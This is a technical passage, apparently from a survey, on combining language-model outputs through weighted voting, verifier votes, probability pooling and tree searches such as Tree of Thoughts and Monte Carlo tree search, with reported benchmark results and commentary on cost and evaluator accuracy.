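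With two options, ISP is a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is 1 plus the average of $2c-1$ over its partners. For independent agents that beat chance, the weight lies between 1 and 2. This can break ties and reverse some close votes, but it is too small for one excellent agent to overrule two weak ones. For agents that are 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, the weights are 1.16, 1.10 and 1.10, and accuracy stays at 79.2%, the same as an unweighted majority vote. The general proof shows only that ISP increases the average lead of the correct answer over its predicted vote, which does not guarantee more correct decisions.

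Ai and colleagues tested the algorithms on one answer each from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The tasks were UltraFeedback (choosing the better of two responses), MMLU (four-option knowledge questions) and ARMMAN (predicting who will drop out of a maternal health programme run by telephone).

| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
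| ISP | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

The gains over a plain vote are between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On MMLU, the best model alone would have done better than any vote. Ai and colleagues leave that model out of the comparison because identifying it takes labelled questions, but a developer with even a modest number of them could probably do so. Weaker panels gained more. Across 16 panels, each with one model from every family, the improvement over plain voting ranged from 0.54 to 14.20 points.

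Adding four weaker models to the four strong ones lowered the accuracy of Optimal Weight (OW-L) from 73.66% to 72.44% on UltraFeedback and from 90.37% to 88.49% on MMLU. Extra voters cannot lower accuracy if the agents are independent and the weights are correct, so shared errors or poorly estimated weights must have lowered accuracy more than the extra votes raised it.

### The model's confidence in its own paths

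When all the paths come from one model, the obvious weight is the probability that the model gave each path. Wang and colleagues tried this in the original work on self-consistency. A path's raw probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length and the weighting favours short paths. With PaLM on GSM8K, a plain vote reached 74.4% accuracy and a vote weighted by raw probability reached 59.9%. Correcting for length raised the weighted vote to 74.1%, no better than the plain vote, because the corrected probabilities were nearly equal for all paths.

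Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had more success by asking the model to review each finished path. A short prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the probability of the token for "yes" becomes a score $c_i$. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

A very high $T$ makes the weights equal, as in self-consistency, and a very low one selects the answer of the single most confident path. The researchers tuned $T$ on a tenth of the labelled data. Across nine models and four benchmarks, weighting ten paths raised accuracy over a plain vote by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, which is less than one percentage point for a model at 80%. A plain vote needed 18.6 paths on average to match ten weighted ones, so the reduction in computation was larger.

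Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless as weights. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every easy answer and 0.05 to every hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they are identical for all paths on the same question, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one. The relevant measure is how often a correct path scores higher than a wrong path on the same question. With the review score, this happened 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A binary version, in which the model rated its answer 0 or 1, had the smallest calibration error of the four methods, but it scored the correct path higher only 52.2% of the time and helped the vote least.

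*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, which uses token probabilities to measure confidence along each reasoning path. Confidence is high where a few candidate tokens hold nearly all the probability. The results below come from 512 paths per problem on AIME and on HMMT, a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament. The middle column shows results with every path weighted by its average confidence. The last column shows results with only the 10% of paths that have the highest confidence over their final 2,048 tokens.

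| Model and contest (2025) | Plain vote (%) | Weighted vote (%) | Top tenth only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting alone hardly changed accuracy, while discarding 90% of the paths raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the DeepConf weights again changed the result only marginally with 128 paths, except when 90% of the paths were discarded. The reduction in computation is clearer. A version that abandons low-confidence paths early and stops once the vote is settled generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 full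 paths, mostly with similar accuracy.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared a plain vote with seven weighted votes, six using a different signal each and one using a learned combination. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, which gave 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than the plain vote. Without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

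The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining thousand or so, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, a net gain of roughly 0.2 points. The two votes seldom differ partly because of arithmetic. If eight paths split five to three, the three must have on average more than 1.67 times the weight of the five to overturn the result, and confidence scores rarely differ that much. Taubenfeld and colleagues reported a positive result, but their average gain was also small. Three of their four benchmarks had about 5,000 questions each, enough to detect it.

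Althoubi also found that a signal's direction can reverse when a model reasons before answering. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, using the same parameters. In a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, the probability of the answer token had a coefficient of +0.129 for the 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so with reasoning, higher confidence lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer. Althoubi suggests that after a long chain of thought this probability reflects how settled the answer is, whether right or wrong. The reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the coefficient was negative in both modes. Each coefficient also depends on the other signals in the formula, so the sign for one signal alone might differ.

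On benchmarks other than the one Althoubi fitted it on, the learned combination predicted correctness no better than simple agreement among the paths. The 280 comparisons tested weighting eight paths, not filtering hundreds, so they do not contradict DeepConf's filtering results. They also do not contradict Optimal Weight, whose theory gives no reason to weight equally accurate voters unequally.

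### Trained scorers and verifier votes

A process reward model is a second model trained to rate the steps of a solution. Best-of-N uses only such ratings, and a plain vote uses only the agreement among paths. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived a weight that uses both kinds of evidence. For a path with score $s$, on a question with $m$ candidate answers that the model gets right with probability $q$,

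$$w = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{correct})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The second term is the same for every path on a question, so it favors answers that many paths support. The first term depends on how sound the individual path looks. If $m = 2$ and $q$ = 50%, the second term is zero. A path whose score is three times as common among wrong paths as among correct ones then has weight −1.10, and each additional path with that score and the same answer makes the answer less likely.

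Kuang and colleagues tested a simple approximation that weights each path by the log-odds of its score minus the log-odds of a threshold $b$, which they chose with labelled questions. Suppose three paths that each score 0.3 support one answer and one path that scores 0.8 supports another. With raw scores as weights, the first answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. With $b$ = 0.5, the log-odds totals are −2.54 and +1.39, so the second answer wins.

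They compared the rules on 32 paths per MATH question, averaged over five small models. The plain vote ignores the scores, so its result is the same in each row:

| Scorer | Best-of-N (%) | Plain vote (%) | Raw scores as weights (%) | Calibrated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM800K 7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 DeepSeek 8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Mistral 8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
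| Qwen PRM 7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |

The gain from calibrated weights over the plain vote ranged from half a point with the weakest scorer to 6.2 points with the strongest. With the weakest scorer, best-of-N fell more than four points below the plain vote. Each calibration used 1,000 labelled questions. Weights calibrated on one academic subject partly carried over to the others, where accuracy averaged 58.2%, against 57.6% for raw scores and 54.4% for a plain vote.

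*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a vote weighted by raw scores can keep failing however many paths it uses, even if the scores are exact. For example, if correct paths score 1 and wrong paths score 0.5, three wrong paths that agree outvote one correct path.

A verifier can also join the vote directly. If its verdict replaces one vote out of seven, it can change the outcome only when the existing majority leads by one. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured what happens on those close questions. Each vote was simply a mark of right or wrong, and the verifier came from a different model:

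| Model that answered, then verifier | Task | Verifier accuracy, all questions (%) | Verifier accuracy, close questions (%) | Change on close questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mathematics | 86.1 | 86.4 | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini | Mathematics | 63.2 | 54.9 | −11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, GPT-4.1 mini | Code | 87.0 | 35.7 | −24.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-lite, GPT-5.4 | Code | 98.8 | 97.2 | +17.5 |

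The sign of the change depends on two cases. When three of the seven votes are right, the verifier helps if it replaces a wrong vote and its verdict is right. When four are right, it does harm if it replaces a right vote and its verdict is wrong. Either way, the chance of replacing a vote on the leading side is 4/7. In the second row of the table, 25.5% of close questions had three right votes and 74.5% had four, and the verifier was right on 46.2% and 57.9% of them:

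$$\tfrac{4}{7}\,(0.255 \times 0.462 - 0.745 \times 0.421) = -0.112$$

A verifier's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the model it checked, but it was mostly wrong on the close code questions. That result comes from only 14 close cases on nine tasks, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The setup is also artificial, since marking votes right or wrong requires an answer key. When Shu let the verifier add its own answer to an ordinary plurality vote on the mathematics problems, the 11.2-point loss shrank to a loss of 0.9 points that was not statistically significant. The strong verifier still gained 15.0 points.

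Shu suggests that shared errors might also explain the negative weights in Kuang and colleagues' work, but did not test a process reward model. A simpler explanation is that a low score from a good scorer is evidence against a path, so a negative weight can mean that the scorer is working as intended.

Verifier reliability can also change with difficulty. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a verifier passed 86.7% of correct candidates on GSM8K, 60.8% on 500 MATH problems and 25.0% on JEEBench, which uses engineering entrance-exam questions. It seldom passed a wrong candidate. A developer who set the verifier's weight using GSM8K's grade-school problems would greatly overestimate how strongly a rejection on JEEBench indicates a wrong answer.

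Verification takes less computation if limited to close votes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges voted on programming questions, and test results replaced a vote only when the majority led by one. Tests were needed on 16.2% of questions, and accuracy rose from 82.44% to 85.62%.

### Pooling probability distributions

A vote discards how sure each agent is. If agents can give calibrated probabilities for every answer, a pool can combine them all. The linear pool averages the probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

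Suppose two agents give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the same answer, on a question with two options. The linear pool gives 0.65. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 9 and 2/3, which is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45, and so gives a probability of 2.45/3.45, or about 0.71. The pools differ more when one agent is nearly certain. For probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, the example in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03 and the linear pool 0.25.

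The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the agents update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a later check doubles the odds of the answer in the first example, the logarithmic pool gives 0.83 either way. The linear pool gives 0.76 if the agents update first and 0.79 if their probabilities are pooled first. Theorists have often dismissed the linear pool for failing this and similar tests, though *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) suggests that they may have been too hasty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the logarithmic pool has typically done better on real forecasts.

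Neither pool adds up the agents' evidence as if it were independent. If the two agents started from even odds and saw independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied, giving combined odds of 6, or a probability of 0.86. Averaging suits agents that have mostly seen the same evidence, while the log-odds vote adds the agents' log-odds and so assumes that their evidence is independent.

Pooling is harder with language models because they can be nearly certain of a wrong answer. If one agent gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.999999 and two others give it 0.1, the linear pool gives it 0.40 and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.96. The answer-token probabilities that Bahuguna measured on GPQA were even more extreme, so a few paths would determine the result if the probabilities were pooled without recalibration. If each path puts all its probability on its own answer, the linear pool gives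 each answer its share of the votes, as in self-consistency.

### Reliability from labelled questions

Weights are most likely to help when agents clearly differ in skill and a developer can measure the difference. Small samples make the log-odds formula unstable. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten questions, which would give it infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for such cases, the measured accuracy minus one half. Another common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record, so that ten out of ten gives a weight of 2.40.

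A rough estimate of each agent's accuracy is often enough to set the weights. With 100 labelled questions, the measured accuracy of a 60% agent is typically within about 5 points of its true accuracy, and that of a 90% agent within about 3. Even if the strong agent in the 90%, 60% and 60% panel were measured at 87% and both weak ones at 65%, its log-odds weight would be 1.90 against their combined 1.24, so the vote would still follow it.

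The labelled questions should also show which agents tend to get the same questions wrong, since accuracy alone does not. If the two 70% agents in the 80%, 70% and 70% panel always give the same answer, log-odds weighting still treats them as independent and gives them a combined weight of 1.69, against 1.39 for the better agent. They then decide every question, and the panel's accuracy is 70%. Counting them as one agent reduces their combined weight to 0.85, so the better agent decides and accuracy returns to 80%.

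## Searching a tree of partial solutions

Voting, weighted or not, selects among completed solutions. If a model usually goes wrong at its first step, most of the tokens used to complete those solutions are wasted. Tree search avoids some of this waste by evaluating partial solutions.

### The Tree of Thoughts algorithm

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of tree search that most later work builds on. It represents a problem as a tree in which each node is a state, containing the problem and the steps written so far, and each branch adds one more step.

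The developer first decides how large a step should be. A step must be small enough that the model can generate several sensible versions, and large enough that the model can evaluate whether the step helps. A step may be one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword, or a whole plan for a short essay.

The model then proposes $k$ next steps from each state. For long steps such as paragraphs, it can write each one in a separate run of the same prompt, because two runs rarely match. For short steps, it lists all $k$ in response to a single prompt, with its earlier proposals in context so that it avoids repeating them.

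A state evaluator, which in the original work is the same model with a different prompt, scores the results. It can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare all the states in one prompt and vote for the most promising. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score one state at a time, such as the coherence of a passage. Either prompt can be run several times to reduce noise.

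Finally, a search rule decides where to continue. Breadth-first search handles the tree level by level. If $S_{t-1}$ holds the states kept so far and $G(s)$ the steps proposed from state $s$, then

$$S'_t = \{[s,z] : s \in S_{t-1},\ z \in G(s)\}, \qquad S_t = \text{the } b \text{ highest-scoring states in } S'_t$$

Depth-first search instead follows the most promising state downwards. When a state's score is at or below a set threshold, the search abandons it, backtracks to its parent and tries the next step there. Breadth-first search never returns to a state it has dropped, so its only protection against a bad score is the breadth $b$. A single chain of thought is the special case with one proposal and one state per level. Several agents can each run such a search and then vote.

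### A Game of 24 puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Yao and colleagues give the example 4, 9, 10 and 13. One step replaces two numbers with their result, so three steps finish the puzzle. Here are five possible first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
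|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

The evaluator has to separate the first three states from the last two without solving the whole puzzle. For 4, 4 and 10, it may quickly find (10 − 4) × 4 and rate the state "sure". For 10, 13 and 13, no quick attempt works, but the numbers are not obviously too big or too small, so it will probably rate the state "maybe". With five proposals and $b = 5$, the search keeps all five states at this level whatever their ratings.

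At the second level, the model proposes five steps from each state, giving 25 candidates. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, while 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24. Each candidate now has only two numbers left for the evaluator to score, and the search keeps the best five. At the third level, the model finds 4 × 6 = 24, and a last call to it writes out the full expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

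A single chain has to stick with one first step. About 60% of the ordinary chains GPT-4 wrote for such puzzles made 24 unreachable with their first step, as 4 + 9 does here.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023:

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer without steps | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0 |
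| Up to 10 revisions, with feedback on whether the answer was right | 27 |
| Best of 100 answers without steps | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, one state kept per level | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept per level | 74 |

The usual summary of this experiment, 4% against 74%, compares one short chain with a search that used far more compute. The comparison with self-consistency also unfairly favors the tree, because voting is a poor way to choose an answer here. A puzzle may have several correct expressions, which split the vote, and a program can check any expression at once. A developer can therefore check the answers from all 100 chains and keep a correct one. This makes the fairest baseline the "best of 100" score of 49%, which is the share of puzzles that at least one chain solved. The 100 chains took 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle and the tree 5,500,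 so the tree gained 25 points with slightly less text.

The gain depends heavily on the task. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a simpler two-level tree scored 90%, compared with 86% for a single chain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly test knowledge, the tree scored 83% and the chain 82%. The Game of 24 result also depends on the puzzles and the implementation. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later test in which Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles.

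Later methods did better on the game. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with 15,300 tokens per puzzle. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% for a method that reasons forward from the four numbers and backward from 24, and uses a program to match the two ends. The game is only a test of search, though, because an ordinary program can quickly try every way to order the numbers and choose the operations. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts $4! \times 4^3 = 1{,}536$ of them.

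### Reasoning models without a tree

Reasoning models do some of this search inside one chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes long chains in which the model reflects, backtracks and tries alternatives, which older models rarely do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs search trees from the text that reasoning models write while playing a game. Models that searched more won more often. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium.

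On the Game of 24, reasoning models from 2025 were far better than GPT-4's single chains but still unreliable. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) gives these scores for models working without an external search:

| Model | Easier puzzles (%) | Harder puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 65 |
| OpenAI o3 | 85 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62 | 32 |

An earlier test, *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), reported scores of 73% and 27% for OpenAI's o1, which often wrongly decided that a puzzle had no solution. Scores depend heavily on the puzzles and the prompt. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of a different set, using an average of 1.13 paths per puzzle and a prompt chosen by a trained selector. Newer reasoning models are stronger, so the 2025 scores should be treated as a lower bound. Before building a tree search around a current model, it is worth measuring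 how well the model does alone.

Extra attempts can help even a model that backtracks. Majority voting raised DeepSeek-R1's score in a mathematics evaluation from 79.8% to 86.7%, because its long chains sometimes got stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

### What a tree costs

Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, gives the number of steps that a breadth-first search generates down to depth $D$, with $k$ proposals per state and at most $b$ states kept:

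$$C(D) = \sum_{t=0}^{D-1} k\,\min(b, k^t)$$

A search of depth 3 with five proposals per state and five states kept per level generates 5, 25 and 25 steps, or 55 in all. Rating each step three times takes 165 calls. If one prompt returns all five proposals for a state, generating the steps takes 11 calls, so ratings account for 165 of the 176 calls. At depth 10, the same settings give 230 steps and 690 ratings. Each level after the first adds the same number of calls, because the search keeps at most $b$ states per level.

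Tree of Thoughts reportedly cost $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle, against $0.47 for 100 chains. The $0.74 figure looks doubtful, because the tree used fewer tokens than the 100 chains, and the token prices implied by the other methods' costs would put its cost at about half that. Yao and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts can need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as simpler prompting.

Checks that need little compute can remove many candidates before the model rates them. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a search where a program first rejects steps that break formal rules. If it rejects a share $\rho$ of the candidates, the neural scorer needs only $1-\rho$ of its former compute, so rejecting 40% of them cuts that compute by 40%. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) applies a rule from classical planning that discards states containing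 nothing sufficiently new. On average, the rule could discard 88.2% of the states in a Game of 24 puzzle.

### How accurate the state evaluator must be

Tree search fails if it discards every partial solution that leads to a correct answer. If the correct branch survives each level with probability 0.9, it survives three levels with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, and ten levels with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. To survive ten levels 90% of the time, it would need a 99% chance at each one.

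That chance depends on whether the model proposes a workable step and whether the evaluator ranks it high enough to keep. Ranking is hard because a good state competes with many bad ones. Suppose one of 25 candidates is workable, the search keeps the top five, and the workable state's comparisons with the bad ones are independent. If it outscores each bad one 90% of the time, it makes the top five 91% of the time. If it does so only 80% of the time, it makes the top five 46% of the time. Over three such levels, the chance of keeping the workable state each time is 77% in the first case and 10% in the second. The search is more likely to succeed on puzzles with several workable states per level.

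Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found a similar threshold by experiment. A small model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL database queries, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. They built artificial evaluators that had access to the right answer and returned a true score with a chosen probability, and an inverted score otherwise. Up to an evaluator accuracy of 80%, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking, another name for best-of-N. At 90% it began to do better.

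Few real evaluators reached that level. The table gives the share of pairs, each with a correct and a wrong program, in which the evaluator gave the correct one the higher score:

| Evaluator | Spider, SQL (%) | Bird, harder SQL (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

Running the programs and showing GPT-3.5 the results raised its accuracy to 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. Even then, tree search had no clear advantage over re-ranking, scoring 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird. A question from Bird took 263 seconds with tree search and 18 seconds with re-ranking. The 90% figure comes from one small generator and two kinds of task, so it is only a rule of thumb.

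Chen, Wang and colleagues appear to disagree, since they conclude that the model that proposes steps matters more than the one that judges them. They tried Llama 3 and Gemma models of different sizes in the two roles on the Game of 24:

| Model that proposes steps | One chain (%) | Tree, 2B evaluator (%) | Tree, 8B evaluator (%) | Tree, 70B evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.57 | 0.18 | 1.29 | 1.85 |
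| Llama 3 70B | 10.44 | 10.76 | 33.38 | 33.76 |

When the 8B model proposed steps, the tree was at best barely better than a single chain, because the model seldom proposed a workable step for any evaluator to select. When the 70B model proposed steps, replacing the 2B evaluator with the 8B one tripled the success rate, but moving up to the 70B evaluator changed almost nothing. The 8B and 70B models were about equally good judges. In tests with artificial evaluators of controlled accuracy, success rose with evaluator accuracy for every proposing model.

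Yao and colleagues also found that using the stronger model mattered more for proposing steps than for judging them. GPT-4 solved 74% of puzzles when it did both. The score fell to 64% when GPT-3.5 judged the steps GPT-4 proposed, and to 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 judged them. To save money, a system can use the strong model for proposals and a cheaper one for ratings, after checking on labelled examples that the cheaper one still keeps the right states.

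Evaluators can also reject correct partial solutions. In Yao and colleagues' crossword test, a depth-first search abandoned any state in which a remaining clue looked impossible to fill. It filled in 60% of the words and completed 4 of 20 puzzles, while single chains filled in 15.6% of the words. But GPT-4 rejected some correct grids because it mistook rare words, such as "agend", for errors. Without the pruning rule, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles that the pruned search missed, but it filled in only 41.5% of the words overall.

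Evaluators can be built in other ways besides prompting. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for searching mathematical proofs, can also score a step by the model's own token probabilities, with a trained reward model, or with a judge model that sees the current state of the proof. Process reward models seem well suited to scoring partial solutions. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a whole path as the product of its step scores, each being the probability that a step is correct if the earlier ones are. This product can favour shorter partial solutions over longer ones that are just as sound. For example, ten steps scored at 0.95 give a path score of 0.60, while five such steps give 0.77.

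*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested such a scorer on 23 mathematics benchmarks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the solutions. Best-of-8, which picks the solution the scorer rates highest at the last step, averaged 72.7%. Two versions of beam search, a breadth-first search that here kept four states, averaged 71.8% and 71.9%, and a plain vote over eight paths averaged 71.4%. None of the tree methods beat best-of-8, and they generated considerably more tokens.

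The scorer was less reliable at earlier steps. Its correlation with eventual correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search has to rely on the scorer at these early steps, whereas best-of-8 uses it where it is most accurate. The scorer also did worse on kinds of problems missing from its training data. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) adds that the usual training objectives penalise steps that do not immediately look promising, which is a handicap when successful paths are rare.

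### Monte Carlo tree search

Since a finished solution is easier to judge than a partial one, Monte Carlo tree search judges a state by completing it. It repeats four operations until the budget runs out:

1. Select: starting at the root, follow promising branches down to a state that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Expand: ask the model for new steps from that state.
3. Roll out: let the model finish the solution from there, without further branching.
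4. Backpropagate: score the finished solution and update the average score and visit count of every state on the path back to the root.

A common selection rule picks the branch with the highest value of

$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the branch's average score, $n_i$ its number of visits, $N$ the number of visits to its parent and $c$ a constant. Suppose one first step has averaged 0.5 over eight visits and another 0.4 over two. With $c = 1$ the first gets 1.04 and the second 1.47, so the search tries the second again, because two visits say little about it. As visits accumulate the second term shrinks and the average score dominates.

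In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank of the tree methods, probably because it used only the scores of finished solutions. It still averaged 71.2%, below best-of-8. Its weakness is that it must use compute on early rollouts before its averages are informative.

### Two tree searches under a token limit

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured how two recent tree searches, DPTS and SSDP, use a limited number of tokens. DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. SSDP extends it by converting each new step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and merging sibling steps whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75. Merging permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the merged step. The researchers ran both methods with two Llama models on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH,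 at limits of 3,000 to 10,000 generated tokens per problem.

They recorded how often each search produced any finished answer, right or wrong:

| Benchmark and model | Method | 3,000 tokens (%) | 5,000 (%) | 8,000 (%) | 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 8B | DPTS | 26.0 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | SSDP | 67.4 | 76.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | DPTS | 67.4 | 92.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
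| GSM8K, Llama 8B | SSDP | 94.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | DPTS | 50.0 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | SSDP | 42.7 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 41.7 |

With the 8B model and a budget of 3,000 tokens, DPTS gave no answer on 74% of the MATH problems. It spent the tokens on many partial solutions and ran out before completing one. With the 3B model, raising the budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens increased its accuracy on MATH from 23.4% to 45.5%.

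SSDP found first answers quickly but used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever the token limit. On GSM8K with the 3B model, it ran out of states to expand on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and its accuracy stayed between about 23% and 25%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's embeddings lie closer together, so a fixed threshold merges steps that are different.

The study has no single-chain baseline and no vote, so it does not establish whether the searches were worth running. There is reason to doubt that they were. Chains in Bahuguna's GPQA experiments averaged about 600 tokens, and at that length 3,000 tokens would be enough for five complete chains, each with an answer. SSDP with the 8B model scored 56.6% on GSM8K, while a single chain from the similar LLaMA3-8B scored 68% in Li's experiments, though with a different prompt and on only 100 questions.

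### Branching only where the next step is uncertain

Much of the computation in a tree search goes to steps that offer no real choice. Branches can also be near copies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked for eight responses to each creative prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. At temperature 0.7, a one-level Tree of Thoughts gave 2.27 and separate chains gave 2.59. Their own method, which starts each branch from a different instruction, such as a personality or an intended audience, gave 4.57. Mathematics leaves less room for variety, but duplicate branches waste tokens there too.

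Li's Chain-in-Tree deals with this by deciding whether to branch before expanding the tree. In the simpler version, the model writes one next step and a judge model evaluates whether the step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the search accepts the step without branching. If the first seven of ten steps are routine, a search that makes five proposals per state and keeps five states generates 7 + 55 = 62 steps instead of 230.

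The other version samples several next steps, groups the equivalent ones and continues without branching if the largest group holds at least half of them. This rule has the same weakness as plurality voting. In the tank example, half of the second model's paths made the same mistake about the leak. If that mistake appeared in the first step, the search could continue from it without ever exploring the correct alternative.

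Li tested the method on 100 questions from each benchmark. These are the results for breadth-first Tree of Thoughts with the single-judge version:

| Model and benchmark | One chain (%) | Full tree (%) | Chain-in-Tree (%) | Running time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 96 | 98 | 97 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH | 79 | 87 | 86 | 78 |
| LLaMA3-8B, GSM8K | 68 | 79 | 73 | 73 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MATH | 34 | 39 | 27 | 69 |
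| LLaMA3-8B with Qwen3-32B as judge, GSM8K | 68 | 79 | 77 | 71 |
| LLaMA3-8B with Qwen3-32B as judge, MATH | 34 | 39 | 36 | 40 |

With the stronger model, Chain-in-Tree kept nearly all of the tree search's accuracy in less than a quarter of the running time. When LLaMA3-8B judged its own steps, accuracy on MATH fell below that of a single chain, probably because the judge approved too many steps and closed off alternatives. A stronger judge recovered most of the loss but saved less time on MATH. Li's summary figure of 75% to 85% less running time therefore applies to the favourable cases.

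The sampling version was less predictable. With LLaMA3-8B as the main model and Qwen3-32B grouping the samples, it took 63% longer than the full tree on MATH because a few problems produced unusually deep or wide trees. Li compared the full trees with single chains but not with a vote over several chains, so Qwen3-32B's 8-point gain on MATH may come as much from the number of attempts as from the search.

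## Combining several trees into one answer

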